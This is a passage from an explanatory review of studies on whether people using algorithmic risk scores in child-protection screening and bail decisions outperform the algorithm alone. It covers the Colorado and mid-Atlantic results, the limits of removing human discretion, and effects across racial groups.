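Notes from the teams' discussions suggest how a score could help people who didn't follow it. When teams could see the score, they more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether something in the family's situation was new. Grimon and Mills suggest that the tool saved teams the work of piecing together the family's history, so they could pay more attention to what had changed. But the researchers can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded teams to think about the family's history.

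The harm index fell by about 0.1 standard deviations in cases where the notes showed uncertainty, which made up about half of the total, and didn't fall in the rest. This fits the idea that support helps most when people's own reasons are inconclusive, although the measure of uncertainty was crude, since even a question mark in the notes counted.

There are also good reasons not to investigate every child with a high score. The score predicts how likely a child is to enter foster care, not how much an investigation would help. The county had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the year before the report, and another visit to them might have added little.

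### Would it be better to remove discretion?

None of these studies let an algorithm make real decisions by itself, so they can only estimate what would have happened.

| | Bail in a mid-Atlantic city | Bail in Dane County | Child protection in Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision makers | 62 judges | One judge | About 170 workers, in teams |
| Effect of showing the score | Not measured | No change in accuracy | Less harm to children |
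| People with the score, compared with the algorithm alone | 90% of judges worse | Better for two of three outcomes | Probably at least as good |
| Comparison at the same release or investigation rate | Yes | No | Yes |

For Colorado, Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that children whom only the workers would have investigated would have been no worse off without a visit. They then tried a range of values for how much a visit would help the children whom only the algorithm would have selected. Under realistic values, the algorithm alone still did no better than workers with the score. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the evidence is weaker than the paper's claim that workers with the score would outperform the algorithm alone.

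A rule requiring investigation of every child with the top score would probably not have helped much either. Among top-scoring children the teams didn't investigate, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team couldn't see the score, but only 0.1 above when it could. Teams that saw the score were already investigating most of the children such a rule would protect.

The strongest case for limiting discretion comes from the mid-Atlantic city. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating release decisions there without changing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year. They also calculate that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%. But because more people would be free, the number who committed misconduct would rise from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants.

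Always following the algorithm would have improved most of those judges' predictions, but the court would have lost the improvements the best judges made by overriding it. The court can't let only the best judges override, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them, and a low override rate isn't a sign of skill. The court could instead give the algorithm the information the better judges use, or train other judges to use that information, but the study didn't test either approach.

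The bail results would also matter less if misconduct were the wrong thing to measure. In that city, the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the researchers could measure almost everything judges were supposed to consider. A judge might still have had other aims, such as letting a defendant keep his job. The results were similar for defendants of different races, ages and education levels, so hidden aims are a less likely explanation, though still possible. In sentencing, judges may legitimately consider punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of reoffending, so an override that leads to more reoffending isn't necessarily a mistake.

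The Colorado score left out even more relevant information. State law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and the child's score is low. Following the score alone would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers investigated, apparently without further reducing harm to them. Workers who had the score may also have treated Black children more equally. They investigated low-scoring Black children at a rate similar to that for other low-scoring children, while workers without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate the Black children. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of that change is very uncertain.

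All of these estimates assume that people would keep entering the same information if the algorithm made the decision. Court officers and social workers who couldn't override the result might instead adjust what they entered, as some clinicians in the English chest pain clinics did.
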